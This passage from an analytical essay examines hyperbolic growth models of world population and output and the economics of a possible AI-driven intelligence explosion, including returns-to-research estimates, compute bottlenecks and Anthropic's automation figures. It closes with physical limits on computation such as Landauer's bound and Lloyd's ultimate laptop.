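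The first assumption comes from Malthus. Land is fixed, so with a given technology more people means less income per head, and population rises until income falls to subsistence. Better technology therefore eventually supports more people at the same standard of living. The second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. A population twice as large has twice as many inventors, so its technology improves at twice the percentage rate. Together, these assumptions imply that population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which produces a hyperbola.

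Kremer tested whether larger populations produce more ideas and so grow faster. Using population estimates going back a million years, he found that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to population for most of that time. He also used a test that did not depend on the shape of one curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the larger regions had higher population densities, and the people of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in the plants and animals available for farming. Still, the comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than another good curve fit would be.

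Yakovenko writes the feedback as two linked equations. Knowledge, in a broad sense that includes infrastructure, grows in proportion to itself and to population, and the growth rate of population depends on knowledge in turn. The resulting population growth rate is the sum of a constant and a term proportional to population. Growth is nearly exponential while the population is small and the constant dominates, then becomes hyperbolic as the population grows and the second term dominates.

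This mechanism is not guaranteed to continue, because it depends on the Malthusian assumption that each gain in output leads to a gain in population. Kremer knew that rich societies have fewer children, and a fuller version of his model lets population growth fall at high incomes.

### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the same history as a series of distinct growth periods. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of estimated world output with a combination of three exponentials, which he identified with hunting, farming and industry. Their doubling times were 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years respectively. The world economy has grown more slowly than the last figure implies because, in his model, it is still a mixture of farming and industry.

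Output grew about 246 times faster under farming than under the mode before it, and about 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If a fourth mode brought a similar speed-up, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Each earlier mode had also multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over, and Hanson concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

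The evidence for this forecast is weak, because it assumes that a third transition will resemble the only two so far. The result also depends on the doubling time used for the industrial era. If we use the world economy's recent doubling time of about fifteen years, growth sped up by a factor of about 60 from farming to industry, and another speed-up of that size would mean doubling every three months. Hanson's model doesn't reach infinity in finite time, as a hyperbola does, but it doesn't explain what would cause the next transition, and the existing data are equally consistent with no further transition.

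### Roodman's random curve

David Roodman, then an economist at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the hyperbolic model to allow for plagues, wars and luck. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) used estimates of gross world product, the total output of all countries, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, growth at any moment is drawn at random from a range of probable rates that depends on current output. He estimated from the data how strongly that range shifts as output rises. The estimate was clearly positive, meaning that growth tends to speed up as output rises, whereas zero would have meant ordinary exponential growth. When the model is projected forward from 2019, half of its possible paths reach infinity by 2047.

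Roodman took the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of fairly steady growth in rich countries suggests. He did not believe output would actually become infinite. He also tried a version of the model in which production uses up natural resources, where the same feedback can lead to collapse.

He estimated the feedback at roughly a half, meaning that the growth rate rises as the square root of output. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) implies much the same figure. It finds that world output from AD 1 to 1973 followed a "quadratic-hyperbolic" path, proportional to 1/(*t*ₛ − *t*)², along which the growth rate also rises as the square root of output.

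The formula above gives an estimate of how far recent growth has fallen short. If *B* is a half and divergence is 28 years away, as it was for Roodman's median path in 2019, the formula implies growth of about 7 percent a year, but actual world growth was around 3 percent. Starting from 3 percent puts the divergence in the mid-2080s, almost forty years later. This calculation is rough because it leaves out the random shocks. The model's date is earlier because it is based on the growth rate implied by twelve thousand years of data, which is higher than the actual rate.

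Roodman's own checks showed the same failing. He fitted the model to the data up to successive dates and checked how surprising the next observation was. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was faster than the model predicted, and growth since about 1970 has been slower. Random shocks can easily explain one decade of error, but several consecutive errors in the same direction suggest that the process itself has changed, which a model with independent shocks cannot represent.

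### Is there one curve?

All of these fits rely on estimates rather than counts. Before about 1500, world output is mostly estimated by multiplying population by an assumed income near subsistence, so fitting the output curve largely repeats the population fit. The population estimates are weak too. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put world population at about 300 million two thousand years ago and 600 million some 1,600 years later, which is growth of 0.04 percent a year. The historical atlas by McEvedy and Jones, one of Kremer's sources, gives a starting population of about 170 million, which raises growth over the same period to 0.08 percent a year. Whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution depends on differences of this size.

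Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made the most thorough case against the single curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the evidence for steady acceleration before the industrial era is poor, and that the long-run fits get much of their support from the jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution. A history with roughly constant growth in each era and rapid change between eras would fit the data about as well. Further acceleration is the default if past growth has always sped up later growth, but it needs a specific cause if growth moves in phases.

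Defenders of the single curve can reply that a hyperbola needs only two constants for the whole of history, whereas every phase needs its own starting date and growth rate, which the historian picks after seeing the data. Kremer's mechanism also gives a reason for acceleration, unlike a list of phases. These are fair points in favour of the feedback, but they don't show that one formula held throughout.

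Yakovenko is sympathetic to the hyperbola, but his refit with data up to 2023 doesn't find one hyperbola that fits the whole period. In his data, population grew exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BC, doubling about every 1,900 years. It then grew faster than exponentially until about 1700, which counts against Garfinkel's alternative if the estimates are right. Around 1693 the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled, and only the three centuries after that follow a curve with a singularity in 2030, close to von Foerster's date. Yakovenko calculates that if the earlier curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Von Foerster's date therefore comes from the industrial era, and the earlier seventeen centuries of data that made his fit so impressive contributed less than they seemed to.

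### The slowdown since 1960

The more serious objection is that growth has slowed in the period with the best data. Population growth has been falling for six decades, and growth in world output has dropped from about 5 percent a year during the boom after the Second World War to about 3 percent. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) finds that the doomsday equation describes the first 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that a different, decelerating pattern has held since.

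Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay whose ideas the blogger Scott Alexander credits largely to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives the defenders' answer. Growth used to accelerate because output turned into people and some of those people had ideas. Around 1960 the first link broke: families grew richer and had fewer children. Industrial machinery went on raising output per person, but it did not increase the number of researchers in the way that population growth had. On this account the feedback never reached a natural limit. If AI systems could do research, money could buy researchers again, and acceleration might resume. (How strong the feedback would then be depends on the returns to research effort, the subject of the next section.)

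The account fits what happened to birth rates, and Kremer's model already contained the weak point, but the explanation was written after the break. It also means the defenders can no longer use the curve to predict a date. If growth resumes only when machines can replace researchers, the timing depends on when someone builds such machines, and a curve fitted to output and population since 10,000 BC contains no information about that. If the machines did arrive in 2047, Roodman's median date, the match would be a coincidence.

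Population growth could conceivably accelerate again without machines. *Population Growth, Energy Use* (2018) warns that "renegade" groups with slightly higher growth rates can dominate the total within a few generations. That would require their children to keep having large families, but birth rates have fallen in most societies that once had high ones.

### Different ways to avoid infinity

Since no population or economy can be infinite, a curve that diverges on a given date must stop being accurate before then. Forecasters still have to choose what to replace it with, and its fit to past data helps them very little.

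Yakovenko borrowed a formula from quantum physics that follows the hyperbola until the singularity is near and then turns downward. It gives a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza used a different formula that also begins as a hyperbola but then levels off. The UN's demographers work from births and deaths instead of a single curve, and expect a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024). Johansen and Sornette extrapolated both population and economic indices to a singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and expect a change to some qualitatively new regime.

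Yakovenko's version already looks wrong. The UN figure for July 2026 is 8.30 billion, above the maximum he predicted for 2030. He fits World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but the difference in 2023 was only about 30 million people, less than half the amount by which the UN figure exceeds his maximum. His formula closely matched three centuries of population data up to 2023, but its predicted peak proved too low almost at once. The data had shown that growth was slowing, but the predicted fall after 2030 came from the symmetry of the formula he chose.

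A good hyperbolic fit to world output up to 2019 is also compatible with many futures, including a gentle levelling off, a collapse as resources run out, a ceiling set by energy, and a burst of growth that ends far above today's level. A reader of *Science* in 1960 could have concluded with certainty that the population growth pattern of the past two thousand years would break by November 2026, but could not have learned from the equation whether famine, government policy or smaller families would break it.

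## Models of self-reinforcing progress

Feedback models start from a mechanism rather than a fitted curve. Better AI speeds up research, which in turn produces better AI. The modeller asks when this loop accelerates and when it dies out.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

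Most of Good's argument is true by definition, but its last step, that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, is not. A machine that designs a better successor has produced one improvement, and the next may be smaller or take longer. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject "unquestionably" for this reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or research runs short of some other input.

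The philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into three premises in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). They are that there will be AI (human-level machine intelligence), that AI will soon lead to AI+ (a system more intelligent than any human), and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++ (a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). Each premise holds only if no disaster, deliberate decision to stop or other obstacle intervenes.

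The argument depends mostly on the step from AI+ to AI++. That step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent better than the last, fifty generations multiply ability by 117. If the gains instead start at 10 percent and halve with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

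Chalmers expects the gains to continue because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing important. This comparison is weak evidence for an unlimited chain of improvements, because several other people were close to building computers at the time, and without Turing computers would probably have arrived only a little later.

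Calling an increase "proportionate" also requires a scale for measuring intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, notes that Chalmers avoids defining intelligence by arguing that various capacities correlated with it might explode. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses chess to show why the scale matters. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. On that measure, the programs improved exponentially.

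### The returns equation

Economists avoid part of this difficulty by measuring something with units, such as the efficiency of AI software. Let *A* be the level of technology, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. The usual assumption is

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*r* − 1),

where *k* is a constant and *r* is the returns parameter. At *r* = 1 the growth rate never changes. If *r* is 1.2, every doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15 percent, and if *r* is 0.8, every doubling lowers it by about 13 percent. The table starts all three cases at *A* = 1 with a growth rate of 1 per year.

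| Year | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | no finite value | 148 | 32 |
| 10 | – | about 22,000 | 243 |

The outer columns are easy to check. With *r* = 1.2, the equation has the same hyperbolic form as the population models, with machines in place of people, and the same formula gives divergence at 1/(0.2 × 1), or 5 years. With *r* = 0.8, *A*^0.2 starts at 1 and rises by 0.2 a year, so it reaches 3 at year 10, when *A* is 3^5, or 243.

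After a year, the three outcomes are within about 12 percent of the middle one, and nobody measures AI progress that precisely. By year 4, the highest is more than 150 times the lowest. Progress would still be fast with diminishing returns, which give a 243-fold improvement in ten years.

The value of *r* depends on two effects that weaken the loop. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so adding more of them produces less than proportional progress, which the model represents by raising research effort to an exponent λ below 1. Later ideas are also harder to find, and β measures how much harder. If the supply of AI researchers rises in proportion to *A*, then *r* = 1 + λ − β.

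Many published estimates are instead of λ/β, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of accumulated research effort. This ratio and *r* cross 1 together, but they are different quantities. With λ = 1, the three columns correspond to ratios of 1.25, 1 and 0.83. An estimate would have to be accurate to within about 20 percent to show which column applies.

### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

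The best-known evidence on β is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They compared the growth of technology with the number of researchers working on it in fields including farming, medicine and computer chips. Research productivity was falling in nearly all of them. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from such data that a constant number of human researchers would produce slowing growth.

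Falling research productivity slows growth when the workforce is fixed, but the number of artificial researchers would grow as the technology improved. Chip density doubled every two years for just over forty years, or about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore accompanied about five doublings of density. If every doubling of density also doubled the supply of artificial researchers, progress would accelerate strongly even though each researcher achieved far less than before.

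The 18-fold figure, which sceptics often cite, does not show that a feedback loop must die out. But a ratio of five is not enough to show that the loop would keep accelerating, because chipmakers also needed much more expensive factories, which extra researchers cannot replace. Bloom's figures for the whole economy are less favourable and imply a ratio well below 1.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden applied the same reasoning to AI software in "How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?" (2025). Software matters because it can be improved without new factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the loop in which AI improves its own software from two slower ones, in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI had already taken over all AI research. They thought a software explosion would probably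 compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, but that it was somewhat unlikely to compress ten years into one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that models of this type add all research labour into a single total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing supplies on tasks that AI can already do, from progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

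In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires gains in both AI capability and efficiency. If capability stops improving, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Efficiency matters because the same computers must otherwise be spread across more and more tasks. The slower of the two kinds of progress determines the overall rate. AI never automates the last task, but progress can still explode if the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough.

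To estimate capability, Tadepalli combined the growth of METR's time horizons with the range of times that people need for different tasks. For efficiency, Tadepalli used published estimates of how quickly software comes to need less computing for the same result. The central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for progress to explode. The 95 percent range for efficiency, 0.45 to 2.52, includes both a clear fizzle and a fast explosion. In a simulation that drew the inputs at random from their ranges, progress exploded in 49 percent of draws.

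The 49 percent figure is not a forecast, because the model omits the computing needed to train new systems and to run experiments, and either need could stop the loop. The model is more useful for showing that the uncertainty comes largely from the rate of software efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth exploded, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements of software efficiency would help more than another growth model.

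### Can thinking replace computing?

AI researchers test ideas by running them on computers. If every good idea takes a fixed amount of computing, a million extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

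The price of computing has fallen sharply relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond by buying much more computing per employee, that suggests one input can substitute for the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of computing to labour when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is above 1, a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, they could not, and an intelligence explosion would require existing ideas to make new ones so much easier to find that human researchers alone could have started one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

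Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold for explosive growth. Their second accounts for larger AI systems needing larger experiments, and gives about −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether one counts computing or large experiments.

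The second model's assumption about experiments is more realistic, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. The two reports may define training differently, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know about research computing, the quantity that matters most here.

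### Is the loop already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through AI systems already in use. They multiply three numbers: how much software efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort, how much a better model adds to research effort, and how much software efficiency improves the next model. Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. The first number is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make research at least 15 percent or so more productive.

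Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, AI help went from giving Anthropic's engineers no clear benefit to giving them a self-reported fourfold speed-up. That is a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point, which is too little. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the shortfall is probably larger, but they add that the benefit per point seems to be rising.

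This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. The next table repeats the calculation with other estimates listed in the same paper and shows the speed-up that the 16 points would have had to produce.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | First number | Speed-up needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 19 times |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 12 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 9 times |
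| 10 times | 2.10 | 3.2 times |

If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the reported fourfold speed-up would already be enough. Faster growth in research inputs would have the opposite effect. The paper cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

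The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in "Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?" (September 2026), judging the loop five to ten times too weak. The formula of Cunningham and colleagues gives a similar result if the fourfold figure is replaced with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported for themselves in a METR survey. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains are about 2 to 4 percent per point, or roughly four to seven times too small. Much of the disagreement may depend on which workers' impressions of their own productivity one believes.

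In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the same work, it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent. If a machine did 26 percent of a fixed set of tasks instantly, and people took as long as before on the rest, the whole set would be finished only 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's formula, which lets more of one task partly make up for less of another, would put the maximum speedup at about 2.2 times. Both figures are rough, because leading a task under supervision differs from completing it alone. But the share of work that AI does can rise steeply while the pace stays almost unchanged, until the remaining human share is small and the pace can rise quickly.

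That possibility prompted more than 20 researchers to publish a warning in the same month. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, they argue that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They say some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. A leading developer could then run an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

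Part of the paper's evidence is Anthropic's own data, including the rise to 26 percent. The authors' seniority and access to the laboratories are good reasons to take the warning seriously, but they don't make up for the missing measurement. A workforce of millions would speed up progress enormously if thinking is the scarce input, but far less if computing is. The 2028 date is for when AI could do long projects, and whether an explosion would follow depends on the returns to research.

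### Growth in the wider economy

An explosion confined to software would still have to reach the rest of the economy. Before today's AI systems existed, the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that information technology was replacing people in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?". If it were, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of national income should rise towards 100 percent. Some indicators were moving slowly in the predicted direction, but productivity was not accelerating. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

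Nordhaus's tests have the advantage of using ordinary economic statistics rather than AI companies' reports about themselves. But they are late indicators, because a self-reinforcing loop inside a few laboratories could run for some time before it showed up in national income.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback to the software loop. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher economic output funds more research. Together, these effects can make growth explosive even when no single field could do so alone. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a mathematical singularity within six years. That figure applies only within the model, which assumes full automation of software research at the outset, and the timing of that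 automation is disputed.

### Objections to the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of the intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions they have not supported. Long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so he thinks anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence. He also gives three reasons to expect that growth in intelligence will not keep accelerating. Ideas get harder to find, a process with many parts can move only as fast as its slowest part, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement in performance, for example at chess.

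His demand for evidence is fair, and Chalmers's comparison with Turing does not meet it. His specific reasons for doubt are less decisive. Chip density kept doubling as ideas got harder to find, because research effort grew too. Bottlenecks can ease, and Davidson and colleagues find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The chess argument depends on measuring progress in Elo, and the same record is exponential on another natural scale. These replies don't establish whether growth would explode or fizzle out. That is a problem for defenders who claim an explosion is highly probable, but not for those who claim only that it is a serious risk.

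The AI researcher Toby Walsh raised several objections that apply even if machines exceed human intelligence, which he expected them to do. His argument from diminishing returns is a short calculation. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, supposes that each generation improves by half as much as the one before, and points out that a system could then improve forever without getting beyond double its original intelligence. (This holds if the first gain is at most 50 percent. A first gain of 100 percent leads to a limit of three times the original.)

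Walsh is right that a system could improve forever without getting far, as happens if each gain is half the last. But halving is a severe assumption, and he does not derive it from data on AI. If the gains instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, although very slowly. Whether diminishing returns limit total improvement therefore depends on how fast the gains shrink, which would have to be measured.

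Walsh argues that doing a task well differs from improving one's ability to do it, and considers this one of the strongest arguments against runaway progress. Speech recognition, for example, had improved greatly by 2016 without any deep learning system improving deep learning itself. That evidence is now out of date, because Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that discovered changes cutting the training time of language models by 1 percent. This saving is far from runaway progress, but it demonstrates the ability that Walsh found missing.

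Some people who use these systems hold a milder version of his objection. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepts that models will become central to building their successors but expects friction and repetition to grow as developers add more agents and computing power. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential. Linear progress corresponds to *r* = 0 in the returns equation, where each doubling of technology halves the growth rate. If duplication is ignored, software would need a ratio of 0.5 or less to behave this way, which is near the bottom of Tadepalli's range.

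### Faster minds and shorter loops

Hutter asks whether a society of faster minds would be more intelligent. He imagines minds running as software in a virtual world. If their computers speed up, everything in that world speeds up equally, and the inhabitants notice nothing. People outside see activity that becomes too fast to follow and eventually looks like noise. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group perceives one.

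The feedback loop may work the same way whether minds become cleverer or only faster. If a software mathematician needs ten subjective years to prove a theorem but runs 3,650 times faster than a human brain, people outside get the proof in a day, even though she is no cleverer than before. The returns equation measures research per calendar year, so speed is enough to drive the loop if the minds could already do the research. Speed does not help with tasks they could not do, which Vinge illustrates with the example of a dog that thinks very fast.

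The simplest version of the argument considers only computing speed. Hutter traces it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and AI takes over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. If the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings occur within four years.

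*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a mathematical singularity requires rounds whose duration shrinks towards zero, as these do. If a loop consists of separate steps that each take at least some minimum time, it can complete only finitely many of them before any given date, so it never reaches infinity, however large the steps are. The standard returns equation doesn't show this because it treats improvement as continuous.

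Some steps in AI development are hard to shorten. Developers can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a new training process takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The essay suggests that progress might accelerate while AI replaces human labour, then settle into a much faster but steady exponential once the steps cannot get shorter, and finally level off. The kind of rupture Vinge described could still occur, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

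Early measurements provide limited evidence about long-run growth. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would be alarming, but that pattern would never produce a singularity if it continued. Measured returns above 1 are evidence for an explosion only over the measured range, because returns can fall when the easy improvements run out or rise when machines take over a task that had slowed the rest.

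### Speed is not distance

Suppose software efficiency cannot exceed 243 times its starting level. In the earlier table, technology reaches that ceiling after 3.3 years with *r* = 1.2, after 5.5 years with *r* = 1, and after ten years with *r* = 0.8. The returns parameter *r* determines how long it takes to reach the ceiling, but doesn't affect how high the ceiling is. Raising the ceiling to a million times the starting level would allow efficiency to grow further without changing *r*.

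The ceiling has to come from outside the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several candidates, including the best possible algorithm of a given type, the information available for training, and the matter and energy within reach. The lowest of these limits could be well below what physics allows. Even a confirmed return above 1 would therefore support an earlier date for very capable machines much more than it would support Kurzweil's sixth epoch. An equation that reaches infinity in year 5 does not model stars, distances or energy supply, so it cannot show that intelligence will reach the next galaxy.

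## Physical limits on computing and energy growth

The growth equations have no upper limit, but physical laws impose several. Every computer uses energy, gives off heat and takes up space, and these laws restrict what it can do within those constraints, however well it is designed. An economy that runs on energy faces similar limits. These limits are much better established than the growth curves because they don't depend on a trend continuing.

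### Heat, speed and memory

A computer erases a bit when it resets it to 0 regardless of its previous value. Two possible states become one. The basic laws of physics never merge states in this way, so the lost distinction has to go somewhere, usually into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit costs at least

*k* × *T* × ln 2

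of energy, where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one watt pays for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures per second.

Landauer's limit is the minimum energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases a bit of information. An operation that a machine can run backwards, such as swapping 0 and 1, loses no information and has no minimum energy. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only reversible steps, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle run without giving off heat. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Seth Lloyd, 2000) uses this reasoning to explain why John von Neumann was wrong when he guessed that the limit applies to every logical operation.

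Energy also limits speed. To complete a logical step, a system must move from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for the move. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this time is at least πħ/2*E*, where *E* is the system's average energy (counted from its lowest possible level) and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

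2*E*/πħ

operations per second, or 6 × 10^33 for each joule. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total. Each of a thousand processors gets a thousandth of the energy and runs at a thousandth of the speed.

Memory depends on how many distinguishable states a system has. Eight states can store three bits, because three yes-or-no answers pick out one state in eight. Entropy, *S*, measures the number of states on a logarithmic scale, so the most a system can store is

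*S* / (*k* × ln 2)

bits, where *S* is the highest entropy possible for its energy and volume.

### The one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd applies these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he calls the "ultimate laptop". If it could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10^16 joules by *E* = *mc*², it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. He calculates its memory from the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy, which gives about 2 × 10^31 bits.

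To use all its memory, Lloyd's laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion, a plasma at around a billion degrees. Each bit flips some ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine, so most of its parts have to work without exchanging signals. A calculation in which each step depends on the previous one could use only a tiny fraction of the machine's speed.

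Errors limit the machine further, because correcting them means erasing bits, which it has to expel through its surface as heat. At its working temperature, a cube ten centimetres across radiates 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun. Even with that much cooling, it could tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations. To replace the energy it radiates, it would have to take in the equivalent of its own mass in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd infers that a real machine would have to run well below the maximum. He also warns that "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious designers become.

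Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stores one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons flip it 10^15 times per second, the kilogram performs 10^40 operations per second without exploding. Small quantum computers had already stored bits on single atoms when he wrote. Getting data in and out would still be hard, since reading even 10^23 bits one at a time, at 10^12 per second, would take thousands of years.

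Landauer's limit also restricts the ordinary-matter machine. If each of its 10^40 operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight that strikes Earth. It would therefore have to compute almost entirely reversibly. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste less energy than conventional ones, but they are very far from building a kilogram computer in which almost no step loses information.

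Gravity may lower the top figure. In *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005) start from the premise that no clock can be perfectly accurate, because a more precise clock needs more mass, and too much mass in a small space collapses into a black hole. Imperfect timing makes quantum states gradually lose the coherence that quantum computing depends on, and errors build up. Gambini and colleagues calculate that this would limit Lloyd's laptop to about 10^47 operations per second but leave the ordinary-matter figure of 10^40 unchanged if the machine works in parallel.

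Physicists disagree more about the extreme case of a one-kilogram computer compressed into a black hole. Lloyd's speed limit for it is the same 10^51 or so, while Ng, in *Clocks, Computers, Black Holes, Spacetime Foam, and Holographic Principle*, gets 10^35. Nobody can settle this without an accepted theory of quantum gravity.

### How soon growth would reach these limits

Suppose a one-kilogram machine performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of one high-end AI chip today, and its speed doubles every two years. The table shows when it would reach each limit. The top row is for a machine that draws one kilowatt and erases one bit per operation at room temperature.

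| Ceiling | Operations per second | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit at one kilowatt | 3.5 × 10^23 | 28 | 57 |
| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10^40 | 83 | 166 |
| Gravitational bound (Gambini and colleagues) | 10^47 | 106 | 213 |
| Ultimate laptop (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10^50 | 119 | 237 |

The exact value of a limit has little effect on when growth would reach it. The gravitational bound is about 5,000 times lower than Lloyd's, but growth would reach it only 25 years earlier. The doubling time matters much more. If it were three years instead of two, the last date would be 356 years away instead of 237. Lloyd did a similar calculation in 2000 and got about 250 years, but he thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone could extend Moore's law that far.

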